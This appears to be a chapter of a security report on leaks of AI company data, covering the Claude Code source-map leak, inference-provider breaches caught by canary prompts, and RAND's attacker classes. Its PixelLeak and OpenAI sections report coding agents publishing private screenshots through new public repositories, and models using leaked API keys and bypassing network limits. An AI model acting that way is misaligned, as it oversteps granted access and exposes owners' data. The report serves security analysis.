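When staff uploaded a file, the system put it in a central store and usually gave it a web address. The file was public from that moment unless somebody marked it as private. Unpublished drafts did not appear on the website, but anybody could read them by querying the store directly, without logging in. The store would also return information about which files it held.

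Most of the files were unused images, banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet made public. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft included a warning that the model was far ahead of any other in hacking ability. The files also included a document about a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

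The accounts differ slightly on who found the files. Quartz credited Nolan, a Fortune reporter, and said two security researchers, Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels, then assessed the files at Fortune's request. Nolan wrote that Paz and Pauwels had located documents separately. Fortune told Anthropic on March 26, and the company closed access that day. *How Anthropic's CMS Misconfiguration Leaked the Claude "Mythos" Model*, a less authoritative article, is the only source that dates the start of the exposure. It says the draft had been readable since March 13. Files for older blog posts could have been open for much longer.

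Nobody has reported any misuse beyond the unwanted publicity. Anthropic said the drafts did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. The company announced Mythos 12 days later, so its main loss was control over the timing.

Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration". That is fair, but the public default made the error easy to make and hard to notice. If files had been private by default, an employee who forgot the setting would have left a picture missing from a web page, and somebody would soon have complained. With a public default, the page looks fine and nobody inside the company has a reason to investigate.

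A case from two months earlier suggests this is common. Chat & Ask AI, a popular chatbot app, stored its users' data on Firebase, a Google platform for building apps. 404 Media's *Massive AI chat app leaked millions of users private conversations* reports that Firebase by default makes it easy for anyone to register as an "authenticated" user, and that the app gave these users access to its storage. A security researcher who goes by Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million people.

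Harry told Codeway, the app's maker, on January 20, and the company reportedly fixed the problem within hours. Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* adds that Harry then tested 200 iPhone apps and found the same flaw in 103. Those apps may not be typical, but since about half of them had the same flaw, the platform's defaults are probably more to blame than any one developer.

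### How a debugging file led to the source of Claude Code

Five days after Anthropic closed its content store, it had another leak. On March 31, 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou announced on X that the source code of Claude Code was available to anyone. Anthropic had exposed the code by mistakenly including a source map in version 2.1.88 of the program.

Programmers write a product like Claude Code as many separate files, with comments and descriptive names. Before release, a tool called a bundler combines the files, strips out the comments and shortens the names. The program still runs but is very hard to read. Faults also become hard to trace, because an error message refers to a position in the combined file. A source map solves this problem by recording which line of which original file each part came from. Engineers need it for debugging, but customers can run the program without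 it.

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download JavaScript software. The package included a map file of about 60 megabytes that, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), pointed to a compressed archive in Anthropic's cloud storage. Anyone could download that archive, which contained the original source. The leak therefore required both putting the map file in the package and leaving the archive open to the public. Removing the map file would have hidden the archive's address but left the archive open.

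InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the leak exposed about 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. This was the code for the software around the model, which lets Claude use tools and manages its permissions and memory. Readers also found unreleased features and internal code names for models, along with an instruction for Claude not to reveal these names when contributing to public projects. The leak included no model weights, and Anthropic said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

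InfoQ suggested that Bun, the software on which Claude Code runs, had produced the map by default. But *Claude Code leaked 512,000 lines of source* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, as saying that the cause was "just a developer error" unrelated to Bun. In the same post, which ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* also covers, Cherny said that releasing the program involved a manual step that the team should have automated better.

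Paz, who had also examined the Mythos files, thought that someone had bypassed the usual release checks. Anthropic denied this to Fortune, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. Cherny and Anthropic are better placed to know, but if the usual checks were in place, they failed to stop a 60-megabyte file that should not have been included.

Anthropic had a warning before the 2026 leak. Nolan reported that an early version of Claude Code exposed its original code in February 2025, and that Anthropic then removed that version and took the code down. InfoQ says that Anthropic published source maps in earlier packages in 2025 and that the 2026 leak was reportedly the third error of this kind, while Axios counts it as the second.

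People disagreed about how much harm the leak did. One commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that anyone who really wanted the code already had it, because every customer's copy contained the program in compressed form, with the prompts in plain text. This is a good argument about the prompts and basic workings, but it is weaker for the comments, original names and project structure, which save a competitor much of the work of understanding the program. Axios thought the most useful part for rivals was the list of features that Anthropic had built but not released.

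### Why Anthropic could not get the code back

Anthropic withdrew the package within hours, but other people had already put the source on GitHub, where users can make a linked copy of someone else's project, called a fork, with a couple of clicks. WeAreDevelopers' *The Claude Code source leak*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports more than 41,000 forks by the time Anthropic withdrew the package. The Hacker News later counted 82,000 forks of a version that was still available.

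On the evening of March 31, Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice naming one project and nearly 100 of its forks, and GitHub removed about 8,100 projects. GitHub may act against a project's entire network of forks when the network has more than 100 projects and the notice alleges that most of them infringe as much as the original. It had done so after another Anthropic notice in March 2025, which affected 438 projects (GitHub, 2025).

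After accidentally publishing its own code, Anthropic issued a takedown notice that also unintentionally removed legitimate forks of its public Claude Code project. TechDefused's *Anthropic accidentally triggered GitHub takedowns* reports that the company withdrew the notice for everything except one project and 96 forks.

Even a more precise notice would have achieved little. One programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, with the stated aim of keeping the information available without risking a takedown. Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026) says this version also became popular. Copyright protects a program's text more strongly than its ideas, and many of the people reading the code were interested in the ideas.

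Most people who copied the code did so opportunistically after seeing a post on X. Hardly any were as determined as a thief, but there were so many of them that removing the copies was hopeless.

The clearest known misuse harmed people who went looking for the code. The security company Zscaler found criminals offering what they said was the leaked source, along with a program that installed data-stealing software. Anthropic itself seems to have reserved five package names matching its internal ones to prevent attackers from using them to trick people who tried to build the leaked code, according to an updated article in The Hacker News. The article had originally reported the registrations as an apparent attempt at such an attack. Whether any competitor has used the code is unknown and would be difficult to prove.

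### Backups, checkpoints and other leftovers

Microsoft's researchers meant to share some models but also exposed other files, the worst of which were backups of two employees' machines, unrelated to the project. Both employees had left the company by the time Microsoft published its account. People who share files tend to check the ones they have in mind, and a backup is easy to overlook because software often makes it automatically and nobody opens it unless something goes wrong. A backup can also reveal more than any single document because it copies whatever was on the machine, including saved passwords.

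Training a large model also leaves behind copies of its weights. A training run can last weeks or months, and some of the machines will fail in that time, so the software regularly saves the current weights in a file called a checkpoint. If the run crashes, engineers restart it from the latest checkpoint instead of from the beginning. An early checkpoint is a poor model, but one from the last days of training may be almost as good as the finished model. A company that guards the final weights closely but keeps late checkpoints in general research storage has left nearly the same asset exposed.

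People also make temporary copies to move or inspect data and then forget to delete them. 302.ai's bucket contained more than 26,000 compressed archives of users' inputs, the models' outputs and attached files. If some of these duplicated conversations in the ordinary chat logs, deleting a log would have left a copy in an archive. The archive of Claude Code's source may also have been a by-product of building the program, although Anthropic has not explained why it was there.

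Leftover copies make a small mistake much more harmful. If Microsoft's storage account had held only the public models, the same token would still have let strangers tamper with them, but it would not have exposed any secrets.

### Weights published by mistake

There is little public evidence of companies exposing valuable weights through mistakes like these. Microsoft's link led to models it was giving away anyway, and neither of Anthropic's leaks contained weights. The LLaMA and Mistral weights were leaked deliberately.

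This does not show that weights are safe from accidents, because a company has good reason to keep quiet about an exposure that no outsider noticed, and the known cases are too few to estimate how often it happens. Models can end up within reach of strangers. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* reports that a security researcher found thousands of machine-learning tools open to the internet, some belonging to large technology companies. The researcher said that the exposed material could include the models themselves, along with training data and training settings. Most such models are probably small and specialised, and far less valuable than a frontier model.

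Anthropic overlooked a 60-megabyte map in a software update, but anyone would notice several terabytes of frontier weights in one. A wrong access setting can still expose weights that large, because the owner doesn't have to move the file to expose it.

Developers who publish weights openly could also release them too early by mistake. They can upload a model to a private page on a site such as Hugging Face, then make the page public on the day of the announcement. One wrong setting would publish the model ahead of time. If the developer was about to release it anyway, this might only spoil the announcement. The harm would be much greater if safety tests were still under way, because anyone who downloaded the weights in the meantime could keep them whatever the tests found.

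### Who noticed, and who else might have

| Incident | What was exposed | For how long | Who raised the alarm | Known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2023 | 38 terabytes, including two workstation backups | Link public for almost three years | Wiz | None reported |
| 302.ai, 2026 | 17.6 million files, including over 144,000 chat logs | Unknown | Cybernews | No evidence found |
| Anthropic's content system, 2026 | Nearly 3,000 unpublished files | Reportedly 13 days for the Mythos draft | Fortune | None reported, apart from publicity |
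| Claude Code, 2026 | About 512,000 lines of source code | Package withdrawn within hours; copies remain | Chaofan Shou | Criminals used the leak as bait for malware |

In all four incidents, an outsider reported the exposure. Microsoft's scanner had detected one of them, but nobody acted on its finding until Wiz wrote in. One reason is that these exposures cause no trouble for the people who work with the files. The link downloads the models, the website displays its pictures and the program runs.

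The table can include only incidents that somebody made public, mostly researchers and journalists rather than criminals or spies. The public record therefore probably makes accidental disclosures look more harmless than they are. Also, outside researchers who find no evidence of misuse usually cannot see the owner's logs.

Such searches are also getting easier. Nolan noted that AI coding tools such as Claude Code can automatically search public systems for files and work out naming patterns that a person might miss. Microsoft's link went unreported for almost three years, but strangers would probably find the same mistake much sooner now.

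## Careless sharing, screenshots and AI agents that publish by mistake

Storage and packaging errors usually begin with an incorrect technical setting. Other leaks happen when people make mistakes during ordinary work, for example by sharing a document too widely or pasting confidential code into a chatbot. Increasingly, an AI agent shares the material for them. An agent is a program in which a model works through a task in many steps, running commands and using other software.

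In 2013 Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which studies computer security, defined an unintentional insider as a current or former employee, contractor or business partner with authorised access to an organisation's systems or data who, without malicious intent, harms the organisation or makes serious harm much more likely. The cause can be something the person did or failed to do. This definition covers more than accidental disclosure, because it includes an employee whom an attacker tricks into typing a password into a fake login page.

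### Documents that open for anyone with the link

Scale AI, an American company, hires large numbers of freelancers to write and grade training examples for AI developers. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that Scale had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Its reporters read thousands of pages across 85 documents. Some were manuals marked confidential, with instructions for contractors on improving a client's chatbot, and others listed contractors' private email addresses.

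Scale's staff probably chose this setting for convenience. Thousands of contractors came and went, and a link that worked for everybody saved staff from granting and removing each person's access. But contractors can forward such a link, and it still works after they have left. The clients could not have corrected the setting, because Scale controlled the documents. After the report, Scale stopped staff from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

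### What can happen to a prompt

Samsung's semiconductor division began letting staff use ChatGPT in March 2023, and within about three weeks the Korean press reported three leaks. Two engineers had pasted in internal source code to get help with it, and another employee had submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. All three meant to send the text, but they seem to have thought of ChatGPT as a tool, like a spelling checker, and overlooked that they were sending company secrets to another company's servers. In May Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices, partly because it couldn't retrieve or delete the data on those servers.

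No evidence emerged that an outsider read Samsung's code, but Samsung had no way to check. The US security company Dragos later designed an experiment to detect such reading. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos sent about two million prompts containing traceable bait to widely used AI services between July and November 2026.

Many customers reach a model through intermediaries. An aggregator such as OpenRouter accepts requests for many models and passes each one to a hosting provider, which runs the model on its own machines or sometimes forwards the request again. Every company along the way can see the entire prompt and response, as *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains. Customers can ask for zero data retention, which means nobody should routinely store the prompt or response after processing the request.

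The bait included web links, passwords for test servers and keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The keys worked, but the accounts were empty and logged every attempt to use them. Each secret went into only one prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of it to that prompt and to the model, aggregator and privacy setting involved, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

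Dragos also tried to find out which companies had handled each request. It included in its requests the address of an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. It also sent slightly malformed requests. Each intermediary wrapped the next one's error message in its own, so the message Dragos received revealed the chain of intermediaries. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

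| Bait | Who used it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| AWS keys | Intruders at hosting providers | Tested some keys within hours, searched for files and more credentials, and tried to create their own user accounts |
| Server passwords | A person on a home connection in France | Took passwords from two prompts and typed in login attempts by hand |
| Web links | Individuals reselling access to models | Opened the links and guessed at login pages |
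| Web links | A Chinese AI laboratory | Fetched links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models |

The intruders had broken into three hosting providers, and none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the intruders stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, which gave them a couple of hundred AWS keys. Keys from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, so the same intruder had probably compromised both. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports that Dragos thought the attackers had almost certainly also copied the real customers' requests that the providers were handling at the time.

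The resellers read people's prompts without breaking into any system. They offered models at the lowest price on an open marketplace and logged the prompts that arrived. Dragos found one intermediary quietly forwarding some of its traffic to this marketplace. Even a customer who had chosen that company carefully could have had a prompt read by a stranger at home.

### Why the bait could not identify the cause

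Anyone who uses a key that exists in only one prompt must have obtained that prompt or something copied from it. The key's use doesn't show whether they exploited a software flaw, found a badly protected log or had help from an employee. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred that the intruder was copying requests as they entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies called this Dragos's interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, zero data retention could not have protected those requests, because the intruder would have copied them before the provider had anything to delete.

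Three breaches is also a minimum, because a thief who copied the prompts but left the keys alone would not have set off an alarm. An intelligence service would have good reason to do that. Dragos didn't name the breached providers, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the industry's traffic passed through them.

Opened links are weaker evidence than used keys, because software opens links automatically for many reasons. Dragos saw some large US providers return to fetch links too. The Chinese laboratory's conduct looked more suspicious because it fetched links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. Dragos's report didn't name the laboratory, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Dragos identified it as MiniMax.

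MiniMax responded on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. It said it had deleted the links and turned the mechanism off on the routes it had confirmed. Apart from the opened links, it had found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or responses in the requests it checked. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

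Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, somebody posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so Dragos concluded that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. But a stored copy of the link alone would have been enough, and MiniMax says it kept a log of links. Its staff may have posted the link while looking into Dragos's complaint. Even if so, the company had kept it for more than three weeks. Some links, like Scale's, give access to whatever they point to, so a company that keeps only the links from a prompt can still have access to confidential documents.

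OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the researchers had flagged some of these and that OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. It also says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers were the three that intruders had entered.

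The hosting provider Together AI gave the clearest account of what caused a leak. Its *Security event* told customers that prompts they had submitted in June and July had leaked. The company had kept samples of customer requests in a private Hugging Face repository to use in software testing. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then included a credential for that repository in the published code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which contained five decoy credentials planted by security researchers. The outsider also tested secrets found in the prompts, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*.

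Together AI may well have been one of Dragos's three providers. OpenRouter lists Together AI's notice among the providers' announcements, and the samples date from around the time of the earliest breach, in mid-July. If so, at least one of the thefts that Dragos detected began with an accidental disclosure, which Dragos could not have learned from the bait alone.

### Credentials in public code

Credentials, such as keys, end up in public code because programs need them to connect to storage or paid services, and the quickest way to test a program is to type the key into the file. The developer, or an agent, may then save the file to the project's history and upload it. Deleting the key from the current version leaves it in the history, which anyone can search if the project is public, so the owner has to cancel the key.

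In November 2025 Wiz published a survey of GitHub leaks at the companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI businesses. Its researchers looked for the companies' credentials in current files, old versions, logs and deleted copies of projects, including in the personal accounts of people who worked on each company's code. They found verified leaks at 65 per cent of the companies. One leaked token gave access to about a thousand private models. Nearly half of Wiz's attempts to warn the companies failed to reach anyone or received no reply.

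The sample consisted of well-known start-ups, so the figure may not hold for the largest developers or for small firms. It also counts a company with one minor key the same as a company with many important ones. The token matters more than the percentage, because that single overlooked line of text gave access to a company's private models.

### How agents published 13,000 screenshots

Programmers check each other's work before adding it to a product. On GitHub, a programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the new code and comment on it. If the change affects what users see, reviewers usually want screenshots from before and after.

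Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on September 29, 2026, describes what happened when developers asked AI agents to supply these screenshots. Glow, a security company, found more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages belonging to developers at over 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the number of organisations at 343 and calls them tech firms, though they included a manufacturer and a travel company. One was a frontier AI laboratory, which Glow did not name.

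The leak began with a limitation in GitHub. A person can drop an image into a pull request in a web browser, but coding agents work by typing text commands, and GitHub offered no command for attaching an image. To show reviewers their screenshots, some agents created a separate public repository, uploaded the images there and linked to them from the private pull request. The reviewers saw the images, so the task looked finished.

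Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, running Opus 5, on a private test version of Minesweeper. Glow asked the agent to change the colour of a header and show the result. In its recorded reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub fetches such images anonymously, so an image in a private repository would appear broken. The agent also treated keeping extra files out of the game's repository as a requirement. To satisfy both constraints, it created "a new public repo" for the two screenshots. In the reasoning that Glow published, the agent did not consider whether strangers should see them.

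At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted images of a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, the images showed the internal treasury system and a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings showed step by step how the software for moving money worked. Glow did not describe the images from the AI laboratory. A screenshot of an internal research tool could reveal a technique as easily as a careless conversation could.

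Agents at a software vendor began using the workaround to publish review screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of written instructions that an agent can reuse. They applied it to every development task and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. Agents repeat a mistake like this every time they use the saved skill, whereas a person's mistake usually spreads only when somebody copies it.

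Security teams were unlikely to see any of this. In 93 per cent of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation. Tools that scan for secrets search text, so they miss an account number in a picture. Some images were attached to software releases, so the repository's list of files looked empty. Glow began notifying organisations on September 9. The manufacturer's billing records were still online when Glow got in touch.

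Agents may not have been responsible for every image. About a third of the organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small free tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and Glow says that agents found and used it at several large organisations. In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) describes over 100 public accounts that leaked work this way. Some developers could have installed the tool themselves, without noticing or caring that it posted publicly. Glow's Minesweeper test shows that an agent can find the workaround unprompted, but one test can't show how often this happens. Glow also sells protection against risks from AI tools, which gives it a reason to emphasise the agents' role.

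### Models that looked for other people's keys

*OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* (Kovacs, September 17, 2026) covers six reports that OpenAI released about misbehaviour by its own models. The models had used leaked API keys (credentials for online services), uploaded data publicly and bypassed limits on their network access. OpenAI published the reports with a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

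A model's public uploads can harm a company in the same way as the PixelLeak screenshots, whatever the model was trying to do. At Together AI, an agent exposed a credential that an outsider then used. OpenAI's models did the reverse and searched for credentials that other people had exposed. A key forgotten on GitHub used to be at risk mainly from people who routinely searched for keys. Now a model may also use it to access a service it needs for an unrelated task.

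OpenAI's agents had behaved similarly during the break-in at Hugging Face in July, but that test had reduced safeguards, so the unusual conditions might have caused the behaviour. In September, OpenAI disclosed a search for keys during training, which makes that explanation less convincing.

### Whether a program can have an accident

Knowing whether a person or an agent posted a leaked screenshot helps in working out what went wrong and whether it will happen again, though the screenshot's owner may not care about the difference. The word "accident" fits some of these cases better than others.

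In PixelLeak, the developers were entitled to handle the screenshots and didn't mean to publish them, so the leaks were accidents on their part. The agents' actions are harder to call accidental. Microsoft's researchers didn't realise how much their link opened, but Glow's test agent made a repository public on purpose, because the reviewers couldn't see the images otherwise. Like the Mistral uploader, an employee who did the same would have leaked the screenshots deliberately but without meaning any harm.

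It makes more sense to treat the developer as the holder and the agent as a tool for handling the asset. The agent has only the access the developer gives it, and nobody authorized it to decide what the company publishes. On this view, PixelLeak was mostly accidental disclosure, and so was the incident in which Together AI's agent published a credential. CERT's definition leads to a similar answer, because a developer who lets an agent publish files without checking them could be an unintentional insider through inaction, even though the agent itself is not an employee, contractor or business partner.

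Calling a disclosure accidental becomes less convincing as the developer learns more about it. At the software vendor, reviewers spent weeks opening screenshots from public web addresses. They may not have looked at the addresses, in which case the disclosure was careless but still accidental. If somebody noticed and let it continue, that person accepted the disclosure, and it was arguably no longer accidental.

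A larger difficulty is that agents keep trying after they are blocked. GitHub's access control worked correctly when it blocked an anonymous visitor from seeing a private image, but the agent treated this as an obstacle to finishing the task. If the company now blocks new public repositories, the agent may find a file-sharing site instead. An agent can therefore meet the persistence test without intending to steal anything.

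The behaviour in OpenAI's reports is even harder to call an accident. The owner may have exposed the key by accident, but a model that uses it is taking access the owner never offered, which is opportunistic at the least. A model that also gets around network limits to reach its goal acts more like a determined thief. OpenAI may reasonably call all of this an accident of training, since nobody there asked for it. The key's owner has no reason to accept that description, and needs to know what the model did with the access.

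## Determined theft and the state-level attacker

AI agents can be persistent, but a person trying to steal a company's models can also study the company for months, try several methods at once and come back after the company has shut them out. The most capable of these attackers work for governments.

### What determination adds

Most criminal hackers don't care whose computers they enter. They try the same few techniques on thousands of organisations and take what they can from the weakest, so a company can avoid most of them by being harder to enter than other organisations. This doesn't help against an adversary who wants one particular unreleased model, because no other organisation has it.

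A patient attacker can exploit weaknesses that exist only briefly. A company that installs every software update within a week is still exposed for a few days after each new flaw becomes public. An opportunist gets in only by happening to scan during those days, whereas a determined adversary can watch the company and wait for such a gap. Some methods are slow by nature, including candidate placement from RAND's list, in which the adversary gets its own person a job at the target.

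An attacker who tries several routes is also more likely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If better defences halve the chance per attempt, that figure falls only to 40 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since a failure may alert the defenders or teach the attacker how the defences work. Even so, a defence that stops 19 attempts out of 20 can be good enough against a criminal who tries once and moves on, but poor against an attacker who keeps trying.

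An adversary who adapts will also avoid the company's strongest defences. RAND warns that extra spending against malicious code does not make up for weak locks or an employee who takes bribes. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". He meant that somebody with enough time will find a flaw somewhere in the attack surface, which is everything an outsider could try to exploit.

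### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The classes describe operations, so one organisation can appear in several. A capable criminal group that sends the same attack to every target is running an OC2 operation. An intelligence agency may run OC4 operations every week and an OC5 operation once every several years.

| Class | Who typically runs such an operation | Rough scale of one operation |
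|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone, and capable groups on low-priority targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
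| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in their standard work | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they care about most | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each class includes the abilities of the classes below it. Higher classes have more money and staff, and an OC4 team can also count on state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. An OC5 team has access and equipment that its government has built up over decades.

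By RAND's definition, the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. A leading AI company could therefore be a routine target without being anyone's top priority.

OC3 is an odd category because it combines criminal syndicates with insiders, and a disgruntled employee may have neither money nor hacking skill. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The employee already has the access that a syndicate would have to work for.

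### Nine ways to get closer to the weights

RAND also listed 38 attack vectors that could help someone steal model weights. Attackers had already used most of them successfully against real systems. RAND included a few others, mainly those specific to AI, because experts thought them likely or knew of secret cases.

| Category | Number of vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software, including flaws its maker doesn't know about |
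| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricks people out of passwords, guesses them, finds exposed ones or extends limited access |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Attacks the system that decides who may enter |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a less protected copy or a weaker way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits machine-learning software, or copies a model by questioning it |
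| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdrops, reaches isolated networks or reads signals that equipment gives off |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Enters buildings, plants devices or, at the extreme, uses force |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Gets in through a supplier's products, code or access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extorts or places people, or puts pressure on the organisation |

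Several of these vectors begin with an ordinary mistake by the defender. Wrong settings, forgotten copies and exposed credentials have all caused accidental disclosures at AI companies, and outdated software is just as common. A determined thief may need no special method if the company has made one of these mistakes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a similar list of 44 vectors for stealing algorithmic insights. The experts they consulted thought that attackers of every class, including amateurs, could readily exploit people and weak internal procedures. A state's extra resources therefore matter less for stealing an idea, which a researcher might reveal in conversation, than for stealing weights, which somebody has to move out of a guarded system.

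### Why eight vectors need a state

Experts helped RAND score each vector for each class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility). They estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. If a vector targeted a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had it. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other methods to copy them.

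Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. RAND concluded that defending against these eight takes specific measures that a company can leave out if it is worried only about criminals and insiders, so many companies may never have considered them.

Each score combined the chance that the weakness existed, the attacker's ability to exploit it and the attacker's willingness to go ahead. States have an advantage in ability because they can prepare before they choose a target. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, and a criminal group that needs one for a single theft must pay the full cost of finding or buying it. A state may keep a stock of them to use in many operations. RAND gives the example of a zero-day in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to develop or buy. A state that already has one may not have to pay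 that amount again for its next operation, although using a zero-day always risks revealing it.

Governments also have powers that money can't easily buy. They can intercept communications on a national network, pressure companies that do business in their territory and, as a last resort, send soldiers. Their officers may take risks that would put a criminal in prison. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state acting in secret, and notes that defense is much harder for a company whose own government uses such methods at home.

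The number eight is approximate, because RAND's scores are rough averages of expert opinion. The experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. They disagreed most about zero-days at scale and about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical traces such as electrical emissions. They agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

The scores also date from 2024, before AI agents did much hacking. Anthropic now believes that AI lets a lone operator run a hacking campaign that used to require a state (Riley, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, 2026). In one case Anthropic described, attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider, and AI agents did nearly all the work (Shao, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking*, 2026). Agents can replace much of the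 staff and time that separate one of RAND's classes from the next. They can't supply legal cover or a tap on a telephone network, so AI probably helps weaker attackers most with the purely digital vectors.

### Two states and Microsoft's old mistakes

States that can use rare methods often break in by exploiting common mistakes. The best evidence comes from two intrusions at Microsoft, because the company and the US government published unusually full accounts of them.

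In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which US officials linked to China, read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The group accessed the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major incidents for the US government, published its review of the intrusion in 2024.

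When somebody logs in to a service like this, the provider issues a token, which works as a temporary pass, and signs it with a secret key. Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's keys and could sign its own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it long before the intrusion. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure caused a large outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a separate flaw, Exchange Online also accepted tokens signed with it for business and government accounts.

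Microsoft does not know how the group got the key. It first suggested that the key had ended up in a crash report, a file that a computer saves when a program fails, and that the group had found the file through an engineer's compromised account. It later said it had found no crash report containing the key. Taking the key may well have required the skill of a state, but the key was seven years old and Microsoft had left it in service, much as its AI researchers left a storage link working for almost three years. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred".

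The US State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. It paid extra for detailed logs of who opened its mailboxes, and its staff had written their own alert for unusual activity. The group still downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails.

The second group, which Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to the US and British governments. In late November 2023 it tried common passwords on a limited number of Microsoft accounts, making few attempts so as to avoid detection. One password worked on an old test account that had no second login step. A forgotten test application still had broad permissions in Microsoft's corporate systems, and the group used it to read the email of senior leaders and of legal and security staff. At first the group looked for what Microsoft knew about it.

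Microsoft discovered the intrusion on January 12, 2024. In March, it said that the intruders had reached some of its source code and were using secrets from the stolen emails to try to get further in. Some of their activity, such as password guessing, had increased as much as tenfold between January and February. This group clearly meets the persistence test, because it tried harder after being blocked.

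Microsoft's test account became a serious weakness because a foreign intelligence service was looking for accounts of that kind. It had done no visible harm for years, and an administrator who found it in 2022 might have judged it minor untidiness. An AI company might judge an old checkpoint or an unused research server the same way.

Attention from such groups seems to be growing. The security company CrowdStrike recorded a 150 per cent rise in China-related activity in 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*. Some of that increase could reflect better detection.

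### What thieves have taken from AI companies

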